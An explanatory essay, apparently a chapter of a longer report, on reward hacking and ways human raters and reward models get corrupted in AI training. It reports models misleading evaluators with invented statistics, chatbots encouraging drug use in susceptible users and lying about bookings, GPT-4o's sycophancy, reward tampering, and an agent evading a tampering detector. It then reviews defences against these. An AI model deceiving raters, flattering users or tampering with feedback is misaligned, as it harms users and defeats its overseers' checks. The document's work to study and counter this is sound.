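The best-known case involved a simulated robot hand. In work that Amodei and others described in 2017, people compared recordings of the hand's movements, and a reward model fitted to their choices was used to train it to grasp a ball. The hand learned instead to hover between the ball and the camera, where it appeared to be holding the ball. A second camera at the side would have shown that it was not. The system, which had no language and no model of its audience, reached this position by trial and error because it earned a higher score.

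### When the rater has little time

Raters may not have time to check everything they could inspect. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training makes a model better at convincing people with little time that its wrong answers are right. Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers to questions about long passages. Each answer picked one of two options and argued for it. The readers had three minutes per answer and could check it against the passage, which was about 5,000 tokens long. Ten students with programming experience judged solutions to programming problems. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct judgements.

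The researchers trained models of 7 billion parameters against three stand-ins for human judgement. Two were reward models, one fitted to careful human ratings of similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models and pick the better one. The third, used for programming, was whether a program passed the two easiest unit tests, because most students in a pilot study had checked programs with a few simple tests. The table shows how people judged the models' outputs before and after training. A false positive is a wrong output that the evaluator accepted.

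| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Overall error rate of evaluators | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, careful ratings | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed in any of these cases, so most of the extra approval was unearned. In the first case, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than chance. Carelessness does not explain this, because the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers trained a model on correctness itself, it improved at the task, and its remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flaws in the human-like rewards caused the model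 to mislead evaluators.

The trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and with invented statistics or selected quotations. Their wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so the students had to rely on tests, and the programs often passed every test a student wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but the evaluator accepted only the trained model's. A detector that reads a model's internal activity had caught deliberately planted misbehaviour almost perfectly in earlier work, but did little better than chance on these programs.

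Very little optimization is enough to corrupt a judgement of this kind. Before training, 29.6% of the wrong programs already passed. If those passes depended on the program and not on the evaluator's luck, selecting the wrong programs that pass would take ln(1/0.296), or 1.2 nats, of optimization. The same selection would take 13.8 nats against a checker that passes one bad output in a million.

The study is now two years old and its models were small. Wen and colleagues also didn't vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, so the results don't show how quickly false positives would fall if people had an hour, or the help of an AI critic. But the evaluators worked under better conditions than many of the raters developers rely on. Wen and colleagues point out that visitors to sites such as Chatbot Arena are untrained and anonymous and may spend about a minute on a vote.

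### Biases that many raters share

Adding more raters doesn't remove a bias they all share, such as a preference for a confident tone. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people tend to approve of flawed answers if they are assertive, long or agreeable. In their own experiment, the error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the training reward, so a majority vote would not have restored the original accuracy.

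Crowd votes have the same weakness, and developers use these votes to train models and to advertise them on public leaderboards. Wen and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Singhal and others trained a language model on a reward model fitted to upvotes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. The language model wrote longer answers of lower quality. Similarly, training on the reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes raised approval by 9.4 points without making the answers more accurate. Both results suggest that a model can win votes through presentation, but they are only indirect evidence about leaderboards because neither experiment measured how many places a model would gain by changing only its style.

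Style is a useful way for an optimizer to raise its score because it works on almost any question. Once a model has learned a confident tone, it can reuse it on the next prompt without extra work, while answering a hard question correctly takes new work each time.

### Flattery and the users who reward it

Companies increasingly train chatbots on ratings from their own users, who cost nothing to recruit. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbots learned it within a few rounds, despite their earlier safety training. They encouraged drug use in therapy-like conversations, agreed with extreme political opinions, and claimed that failed bookings had gone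 through.

More worryingly, when only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy setting responded well to harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sound advice. To see why, suppose each user gives one point for the kind of answer they prefer. Sound advice for everyone averages 0.98 points and harmful encouragement for everyone averages 0.02, but a chatbot that can tell the users apart averages 1. If it couldn't tell them apart, harmful encouragement would score higher only if more than half of the users rewarded it.

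Targeting is also hard to see in averages. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and the starting model would write a harmful answer to such a user once in a million attempts. A model that always writes one diverges from the starting model by 13.8 nats in those conversations, but by only 0.28 nats averaged over all conversations. Williams and colleagues similarly found that, with 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

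Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, but it did improve the test scores. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began to talk users out of booking.

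Williams and colleagues simulated their users, partly for ethical reasons, and designed some of them to be susceptible. The experiment therefore shows what training does if such people exist, but it doesn't measure how many there are. They also point out that paid raters are harder to exploit than users in one respect. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can use only tricks that work on raters in general.

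A case with real users followed within months. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. The company began to withdraw it three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, in a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). In the later post, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

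OpenAI had evidence of the problem before the release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but standard evaluations had found nothing wrong and users in trial comparisons liked the new version, so OpenAI followed the users' preference. The case fits Williams and colleagues' results, but it doesn't isolate the cause of the sycophancy. According to OpenAI's post, quoted in Willison (2025), several changes, including some to memory and to the freshness of the data, had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the sycophancy in combination.

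Raters liked the flattery when they judged single answers, but people who used the chatbot for a weekend complained. Their repeated judgement caught within days what a quick rating had missed, much as a later measurement can expose a hidden prop under a bridge. The complaints came too late to affect the training run, and they exposed the problem because the flattery was so obvious. A chatbot that flattered only one user in fifty would have drawn far fewer complaints.

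### Persuasion by argument

The strongest recent evidence on how well AI can change people's minds comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main studies, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI that argued for the statement, and then rated their agreement again. They did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI. The table gives the average shift each group of human persuaders produced, compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AI systems moved people.

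| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

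The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups this number closely predicted persuasion. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and the share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had made things up.

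For an optimizer, an invented claim is usually easier to produce than a true one, so this result suggests that false persuasion can take less effort than honest persuasion. The returns diminish, though, because persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling added about the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 per doubling. If that pattern continued, another 10 points would take more than 500 claims in one conversation, far more than anyone would read. This extrapolates well beyond the data, but it shows that a reader's limited attention also limits the persuader.

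In a further study, the AI competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation decision. This fading helps little in training, where a rating counts as soon as the rater gives it, but it matters more if someone reviews the same output later, after the influence has worn off.

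The experts in these experiments competed against the AI to persuade survey participants, who had no duty to check anything and no reward for being right. The participants discussed policies on which people reasonably disagree, so a change of mind was not necessarily an error. An engineer who must sign off a bridge design is in a very different position, and a shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale wouldn't necessarily change the engineer's decision. The experiments show that AI can now outdo skilled people at persuading an unprepared audience through text, but not what it would take to get a bad design past a prepared expert.

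### People and reward models as targets

The largest advantage human raters have over a frozen reward model is that they are slow and expensive to question. A million three-minute judgements would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. At the $1.50 to $3 that Wen and colleagues paid for each judgement of an answer, the million judgements would cost $1.5 million to $3 million. An optimizer can have a reward model score a million answers in an ordinary training run. If it has access to the model's parameters, it can also calculate which small changes to a text would raise the score, and no comparable calculation exists for a person.

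A person can also respond to an attempted trick. Suppose one kind of misleading report fools an engineer one time in ten. An optimizer would need ten attempts on average to fool a grader that treats each report as the first. If the engineer stops accepting reports after catching three, the chance that one gets through before then is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. An engineer can also refuse to rate a report until the calculations arrive, which a reward model can't do unless someone builds that step into the procedure.

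Many exploits that work on reward models fail on people, as most of Bukharin and colleagues' adversarial answers did. Wen and colleagues give two reasons why humans are harder to exploit. First, the scores that models learned to exploit in earlier studies were often so simple that the results looked bad to anyone who read them. Second, a model in training receives scores from a proxy for the human rater, not from the human.

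In their experiment, none of the 45 evaluators took part in the training. The optimizer searched for high scores from stand-ins for the evaluators, and the tricks it found also worked on the evaluators themselves. The programming case is the most striking because the stand-in was just a pair of easy tests. Passing them correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as one evaluator's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63) and better than actual correctness did (0.49). Programs optimized to pass those two tests also passed different tests that the student evaluators wrote.

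An attack on a person requires no more than the data needed to predict that person's ratings, a search for tricks that fool the predictor, and some failed attempts with tricks that fool the predictor but not the person. Developers who train on human feedback already have the data and the predictor, because the predictor is the reward model. Since the search runs on the predictor, a rater's slowness offers protection only to the extent that the predictor is wrong about which tricks would work. Making the reward model more faithful to its raters removes exploits that no person would fall for, but it keeps the ones that people do fall for. Those are also the hardest for developers to notice, because the same tricks can fool them.

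### Is there a price at which any rater gives way?

The argument that human raters are easy to corrupt starts from the regularity of their errors. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a written dialogue, discusses the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that human raters are "fallible, breakable, and manipulable" and make errors that have a compact description. If so, a good enough model of the ratings will include the errors, and an optimizer will exploit them. In reply to the objection that a slightly wrong reward should do only slight damage, one participant says that an approximation is harmless if it is roughly right everywhere, but that human ratings are wildly wrong in many situations. People misjudge even their own happiness. For example, visitors to a theme park may spend nearly all day in queues and afterwards remember mostly the rides.

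A more formal argument is that every rater sometimes gives bad work the top mark, so the effort needed to corrupt a rater is bounded, as it is for an imperfect pass/fail grader. A method that works on raters in general can also be reused, like the exploit in Go.

The other participant in the dialogue doubts that the errors must be fatal. With enough varied examples, ratings may show what people value on every dimension that matters, and training on them rewards a mixture of looking good and being good. The experiments give this view some support, since persuasion had diminishing returns and much of its effect wore off. A rater can also make a high score depend on something that words can't supply. If an engineer passes no bridge without a load test, a better report can't replace the test, and getting a false pass is as hard as faking the test.

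Defenders of the low ceiling can reply that the load test, not the engineer, makes deception difficult in that example. This seems right, but someone has to decide which test a given claim requires, and an instrument can't do that. The disagreement is therefore more about procedure than human psychology. If the rater must decide from the optimizer's text alone, there is a ceiling on how hard it is to get a false pass, and evidence from Wen and colleagues suggests that this ceiling is very low for hurried raters. If the rater can demand evidence, and the evidence needed for larger claims is harder to fake, the difficulty can rise with the claim, and the optimizer's best strategy is to persuade the rater not to ask for evidence.

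No published experiment has measured the resources an optimizer would need to get bad work past careful, well-equipped raters. Such an experiment would need raters who know that an optimizer has shaped the work, have ample time and tools, and can ask for more evidence. The researchers would increase the optimizer's resources step by step and record how much it used each time bad work passed, alongside how much honest work would have required. Wen and colleagues used one level of training and short time limits, Williams and colleagues simulated their users, and Hackenburg and colleagues' participants weren't checking anyone's work.

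Even in such an experiment, a successful attack would set only an upper limit on the effort needed to corrupt a rater, and a failed one would not rule out an easier attack. The law of gravity rules out an easy way to press on a weighbridge with fifty tonnes, but nobody knows of a similar law that rules out an easy way to corrupt a careful reader.

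## What raises the cost of corrupting a rater or a reward model

No physical law protects raters and reward models from corruption, so developers have to protect them by procedure. They can restrict the optimizer's search, correct the grader as they find its errors, or use several graders at once. They can also audit and punish false scores, prevent the optimizer's actions from influencing the feedback about them, and give the rater better help. Each measure relies on an assumption about the grader's errors and fails where that assumption is false.

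### Limiting the search

The usual defence is the KL penalty, which lowers a policy's reward as it moves away from the starting model. It relies on the assumption that the grader's worst errors are on outputs the starting model rarely produces. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much protection the penalty gives. They trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters against learned reward models of the same size, and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold reward. With a penalty coefficient of 0.005, the gold reward levelled off (at step 370 of 600 in one run) instead of collapsing. In single runs with other coefficients, the gold reward ended 0.067 standard deviations below its peak when the coefficient was 0.001, and at most 0.007 below when it was 0.01 or 0.05.

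The penalty prevented most of the harm, but a large part of the score was still unearned. Wang and colleagues put both rewards on a common scale and call the part of the reward model's score that the gold reward doesn't support "rent", the economists' word for income gained by working the rules instead of producing anything. The share of improvement that is rent is

1 − (rise in gold reward) / (rise in the reward model's score).

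By the end of training this share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the policy and the reward model.

Stopping early relies on a similar assumption, that real gains come before false ones. In the run that levelled off, stopping at step 370 would have lost no quality. But the reward model's score was still rising at that point, so developers could have seen the plateau only by checking the policy with a better grader.

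Choosing at random among high-scoring options also limits the search. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies this method, called quantilization. Suppose 100 options score above a threshold and 5 of those scores are false. An agent that picks among the 100 at random gets a falsely scored option 5% of the time, whereas an agent that always picks the highest-scoring option may get one every time. The method works only when good options far outnumber falsely scored ones, which is least likely on hard tasks.

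A more recent proposal penalizes steepness instead of distance. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train a policy to maximize

average score − γ × (size of the gradient)².

The gradient describes how steeply the average score changes with the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty steers training away from narrow peaks, where a slight change to the policy would lose much of the score. Narrow peaks are worth avoiding because two nearly identical answers usually have nearly the same quality, so a reward model that scores them very differently must be wrong about at least one. Suppose the true scores of two such answers differ by at most 0.5, while the reward model's differ by more than 3. By the Bradley-Terry formula, people would prefer either answer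 at most 62% of the time, but the reward model predicts at least 95% for the one it scores higher. Ackermann and colleagues prove that such pairs add at least 2 × (0.95 − 0.62)², or about 0.22, times their frequency to the reward model's loss.

To apply the penalty, the algorithm moves the parameters slightly along the gradient, computes the gradient again, and uses the difference to correct the update. In one experiment, this raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, and generating the answers took 7.4 seconds. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after training with two kinds of grader. The automatic checker compared the final answer with the known one and also rewarded correct formatting. The AI judge was a small language model that could see the known answer.

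| Training method | Checker, 0.5 billion parameters | AI judge, 0.5 billion | Checker, 1.5 billion | AI judge, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the larger policy lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems when it trained on the judge's scores. Ackermann and colleagues saw policies use surplus brackets and invented HTML tags to get unearned high scores from the judge. Gradient regularization prevented most of the damage, but a policy trained with it on the judge's scores was still less accurate than one trained on the checker with no penalty. The KL penalty also made the smaller policy worse when it trained on the checker, because the penalty restricts genuine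 improvement too.

Gradient regularization can't remove an error that covers a broad plateau of high scores. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they didn't observe it. Confident answers may form such a plateau, since most small rewordings leave them confident. The proof also assumes that quality changes smoothly from one answer to the next, but changing a single digit can make a correct solution wrong.

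### Collecting new judgements on the current policy

Developers can also correct the reward model's errors as training exposes them. After each round of training, raters compare answers written by the current policy, and developers retrain the reward model on these comparisons before training the policy further. The reward model is then trained on answers similar to those it will score next.

The overoptimization curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning gives a prediction of how much this helps. A policy that moves a distance d, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, reaches a gold score of d(α − β ln d). Suppose developers divide the distance into k equal rounds, and each round follows the same curve from the start. The total is then

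k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d) + βd ln k.

The gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. With α = 1, β = 1/2 and d = 2.7, the gold score is 1.4 after one round, 2.3 after two and 3.2 after four, so the second round adds 0.9 and the fourth only 0.4. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds. Adding rounds also doesn't change the effect of ordinary noise, which is part of α.

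Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the procedure over four rounds. In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human raters, and much smaller reward models learned from its choices. Overoptimization tended to decrease from round to round, as the small reward models matched the large one more closely. In most versions of the procedure, the gains diminished after the third round, and in every version some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

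The best results came from training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far. Later rounds then take more compute, because the fourth reward model trains on 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was also robust, although it limits how far the policy can improve. Policies that continued from earlier ones often failed to recover from overoptimization in the first rounds.

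The procedure assumes that raters judge the new answers correctly. The stand-in for raters in this experiment was right by definition, but human raters make errors, and relabelling passes these on to the reward model. Wolf and colleagues also raise the possibility that repeated rounds only postpone exploitation. Four rounds of ordinary training can't rule that out, and it should be taken seriously because the Go program lost to a new attacker after nine rounds of defence.

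### Asking several graders

A large reward model withstands more optimization than a small one, but *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that developers can't always use a larger one, because reward models usually start from extensively pretrained language models. An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and takes the average or the lowest score. Wolf and colleagues note that averaging gave only limited improvement in that earlier work, so they also tested taking the lowest score.

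How much an ensemble can help depends on how far its members make the same errors. Suppose m graders have Gaussian errors of equal size that are independent of quality, and the correlation between any two graders' errors is r. Averaging their scores multiplies the variance of the error by r + (1 − r)/m. The KL cost of a given false gain is inversely proportional to that variance, so the ensemble multiplies the cost by

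1 / (r + (1 − r)/m).

This factor never exceeds 1/r, however many graders the developers add. If r is 0.5, three graders make corruption 1.5 times as hard, and a hundred make it almost twice as hard. If r is 0.1, three graders make it 2.5 times as hard, and a hundred make it about 9 times as hard. Finding graders that err differently helps more than adding graders of the same kind.

Developers often build an ensemble by fine-tuning one pretrained model several times with different random seeds. Wang and colleagues cite findings by Gleave and Irving (2022) and Eisenstein et al. (2024) that ensemble members with the same pretraining make correlated errors. This is probably because fine-tuning on a few thousand comparisons changes little of what the members learned in pretraining.

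But different pretraining isn't enough either. Wang and colleagues combined a reward model built on Qwen with one built on Llama and trained a policy on the lower of the two scores. AI judges preferred the policy's answers to those of its starting model in 61.4% of comparisons, compared with 66.6% for a policy trained on the Qwen reward model alone. The ensemble's policy also wrote longer answers, averaging 728 tokens. There were only two runs, but a plausible explanation is that both reward models had learned from the same pool of comparisons and both overrated longer answers in the separate training runs.

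Neither reward model could check facts, and each relied on a different substitute for accuracy. The Qwen reward model overrated confident detail, and the policies trained on it invented details about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97% to 100% of test questions. The Llama reward model overrated displays of diligence, and the two policies trained on it left 67% and 98% of neutral factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. Taking the lower of the two models' scores discourages tricks that work on only one of them, but a policy can still learn to give wrong answers that both score highly.

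A reward model can also share its pretraining with the policy it scores. Wang and colleagues found that this raised the scores of the policy's answers by about 0.1 standard deviations but did not make the reward model easier to exploit during training. A fixed bonus biases comparisons between policies, but it doesn't affect which of its own answers a policy learns to prefer.

### Auditing at random with a better grader

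An audit applies a more reliable and more expensive grader to a random sample of outputs. Suppose that deceiving the ordinary grader adds g points to an output's score, that an audit takes place with probability p, and that a deceptive output loses P points in total when an audit catches it, including the g points it gained. On average, deception changes the score by

g − pP.

Misleading a rater lowers the expected score if the probability of being caught times the penalty is greater than the gain. Suppose that exaggerating the strength of a bridge raises an engineer's rating of a report by 4 points. If the developers audit one report in twenty and catch every exaggeration in those they audit, the penalty has to exceed 80 points. If the penalty can't exceed 10 points, they have to audit more than 40% of the reports, or more than 80% if an audit finds only half the exaggerations.

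The penalty can also grow with the false gain. If an audit removes the gain and deducts a further F points for each false point, P is (1 + F)g, and the condition becomes p(1 + F) > 1, which doesn't depend on the size of the gain. When developers audit 5% of outputs, deception lowers the expected score if the fine is above 19 points per false point, provided that the auditor finds the deception.

Wang and colleagues tested such fines on a Qwen policy and a Qwen reward model. An audited answer received the gold reward, minus a fine for rent above a tolerance, instead of the reward model's score. They varied the audit rate p and the fine F while keeping the product pF at 1. In Gary Becker's standard economic theory, equal expected fines deter equally. The table gives the results. Quality is measured by how often two AI judges preferred the trained policy's answers to its starting model's. The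 figure for random audits of 5% is calculated from the reported gap between that condition and targeted audits.

| Audits | Share of answers audited | Fine per point of rent | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | None | 66.6% |
| Random | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Random | 5% | 20 | 70.8% |
| Random | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Random, without a fine | 5% | None | 68.0% |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% |

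Frequent audits with mild fines worked better than rare audits with severe ones. Raising the audit rate tenfold increased the win rate by about 4 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how training handles rare events. At an audit rate of 2% and a fine of 50, a few heavily fined answers dominated each update and made training erratic.

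The expected fines were equal, but the incentives differed slightly. An audit cancels the false gain as well as fining it, so each further point of rent above the tolerance changes the expected score by (1 − p) − pF. With pF at 1, this equals −p, so each point of rent lost ten times as much at a 20% audit rate as at a 2% rate. But cancelling the gain isn't enough on its own, since audits without a fine raised the win rate by only 1.4 points.

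Targeted audits, which checked an answer whenever the Qwen reward model rated it much more highly than a Llama one did, produced the best policy, but mainly because they checked more answers. The threshold was set to audit 5% of answers, but the rate rose to 8.2% as training widened the disagreement between the two reward models. Targeted and random audits improved the win rate by about the same amount per thousand audits. A fixed threshold also means that training can favor answers that fall just below it and so avoid an audit. Wang and colleagues found 3.7% more answers than expected just below the threshold, compared with 0.1% under random audits, but the interval for the difference includes zero.

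Each run produced 307,200 answers, so auditing 5% of them took about 15,400 judgements. At the $1.50 to $3 that Wen and colleagues paid for a three-minute human judgement, human auditing would cost between $23,000 and $46,000 per run. The experiment used reward models as auditors instead, and deceiving them would have gained the optimizer little, because most of its reward came from elsewhere. If an auditor is easy to fool, auditing makes corruption only slightly harder, however large the fine.

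### Separating actions from feedback

An agent may also be able to tamper with the feedback before it reaches the optimizer. Everitt and colleagues model this with a corrupt-reward decision process. The agent moves between states, each of which has a true reward between 0 and 1, but it sees only an observed reward, which a corruption function may have changed. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

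"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that an agent can learn nothing about the true reward without an assumption about the corruption. Every possible world has a mirror world, in which a state worth v is instead worth 1 − v and the corruption differs so that the agent observes exactly the same rewards. For example, a robot that observes rewards for standing in the shower and for baking cakes can't tell whether the shower's reward is false and the cakes' reward true, or the other way round. Because an agent can't distinguish the two worlds, it behaves identically in both, and its average true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. If it averages 0.9 in one, it averages 0.1 in the other. No agent's worst-case loss can therefore be less than half that of the worst possible agent.

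An agent can fail even when corruption is rare. Everitt and colleagues construct environments with at most two corrupt states and many good ones, in which even an agent that reasons about corruption can settle permanently in a bad state. With 100 states of uncertain reliability, it loses 0.99 of a possible 1 in reward at every step. The agent observes each state's reward only while it is in that state, so no other state can provide evidence that the reward is overstated.

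The solution is to let the agent observe a state's reward from other states. If two states both report that the first is worth 0 and the second 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them gives corrupt reports, then the reports must be true, because both states would have to be corrupt to agree on a false one. In general, if at most q observing states are corrupt, a majority among more than 2q of them is always right, so three observers are enough when at most one can be corrupt. A single observer known to be safe is also enough. But the majority guarantee fails for three engineers who are all swayed by confident prose, because all three count as corrupt observers.

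*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated world that researchers at DeepMind built to study tampering. The world stores feedback in objects an agent can move. The distance between two blocks encodes the reward, so an agent can change the reward it receives by pushing a block. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses this world to test a training method that gives agents no reason to touch the blocks.

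In one method, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy at each step, carries out the first, and asks a supervisor about the second. Training then updates the policy using the feedback on the second action. Suppose the agent works or tampers with equal probability, the supervisor gives working 1 point and tampering 0, and tampering adds 10 points to whatever feedback arrives next. In ordinary training, tampering earns 10 points and working earns 1, so the agent learns to tamper. With independent actions, half of the questions about each action coincide with tampering, which adds an average of 5 points to both. Working then averages 6 points and tampering 5, so the agent learns to work.

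The agents had to collect apples in a room and then unlock a door to reach a larger one. The table shows how often each type of agent tampered and how much true reward it earned.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it carries out | 18% | 13.4 |
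| Approval of an independently drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval, which already takes an action's later consequences into account. The agent then has no reason to plan ahead to tamper, though it still tampers when it comes across a chance. Drawing the second action independently reduced tampering to the rate of an agent with secure feedback. The detector had caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it, but one trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector's cut-off.

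The guarantee holds only if tampering raises the feedback for all actions equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because an action may raise approval of itself more than of other actions. For example, an agent might persuade its supervisor that persuasion is good for people. For the same reason, the method offers little protection against an agent that misleads its supervisor, since a deceptive report raises its own rating. The experiment also replaced the human supervisor with a trained network that supplied the value of each action. A human would have to judge actions that the agent never carried out, without seeing their results.

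### Giving the rater better help

Relabelling, audits and approval all depend on a judge who is right in the cases that matter. More training data makes a learned judge better. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with best-of-64 selection, the unearned share of the score fell from 42% for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons to 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000. Gradient regularization can partly compensate for a poor judge. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with it learned as much from a weaker AI judge as policies trained without it learned from a stronger one.

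Other AI systems can also help the rater. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge chooses between them. A simpler method uses one AI critic to look for flaws in a piece of work and report them to the rater. Both methods assume that pointing out a flaw is easier than hiding one, and that the judge can recognize a valid objection.

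A short calculation shows how much depends on the judge. Consider reports that would have passed without a critic. The critic objects to a bad report with probability c, and the judge upholds this valid objection with probability v. The critic also objects to a good report with probability a, and the judge wrongly upholds this with probability u. The critic's help multiplies the odds that a passing report is good by

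(1 − au) / (1 − cv).

The critic improves these odds only if cv is greater than au. In a debate, the opponent objects to everything, so a and c are both 1 and the debate helps only if v is greater than u. A judge who upholds 90% of valid objections and 10% of invalid ones improves the odds ninefold. A judge who upholds half of each rejects half of all the work without changing the odds.

Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, tested a related ability in language models. The models read the history of a game in which a scorekeeper reports the payouts from two buttons. Partway through, the payouts may swap, the scorekeeper may start to report the opposite of every result, or both. The models can't tell which from the reports alone, as in Everitt and colleagues' mirror worlds, so Nik Khah added a verified record of one round. If the scorekeeper's report for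 that round matches the record, the scorekeeper is honest; otherwise it is lying.

A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model identified every lying scorekeeper, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model identified 99.6%. But when nothing had changed and the record supported the scorekeeper, the Qwen model still labelled the scorekeeper a liar 38% of the time and the Llama model 26%. Irrelevant details, such as which letter stood for "honest", affected these verdicts. The study has one author and cost $13.19 in computing. It used models from 2024 that had to answer with a single letter, so current models that can reason before answering may well do better.

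False accusations also weaken audits. If an auditor penalizes an optimizer every time it cheats, but also 38% of the time when it is honest, honesty reduces its expected penalty by only 62%. Developers then have to audit about 1.6 times as often as they would without false accusations to give the same incentive.

In Nik Khah's game the judge only had to compare two numbers. Many arguments depend on claims the judge can't check, and participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments found false claims about as persuasive as true ones. In a debate before such a judge, v and u would be nearly equal. An AI critic can also miss the same tricks as the grader it is meant to help, as a large Llama judge did with most of Bukharin and colleagues' attacks on one reward model. Critics are probably most useful when the rater can check their objections, for example by looking up a passage, repeating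 a sum or running a test.

### The four conditions again

Developers can make a human rater or reward model meet some of the conditions that make a physical measurement hard to corrupt, though doing so involves trade-offs. To meet the others, they have to add a measuring instrument or a sound checker, which is a program that never passes an output that violates its rules.

| Condition | What a rater or reward model can do | Price | What still requires a measurement or a sound checker |
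|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome causes the reading | Judge the output itself, through a channel the optimizer can't alter | Permissions, and approval given without seeing results | Any outcome that the output only describes |
| A large false reading needs a cause of similar size | Fine each false point after random audits | Audits of several per cent of outputs | An auditor whom words alone can't satisfy |
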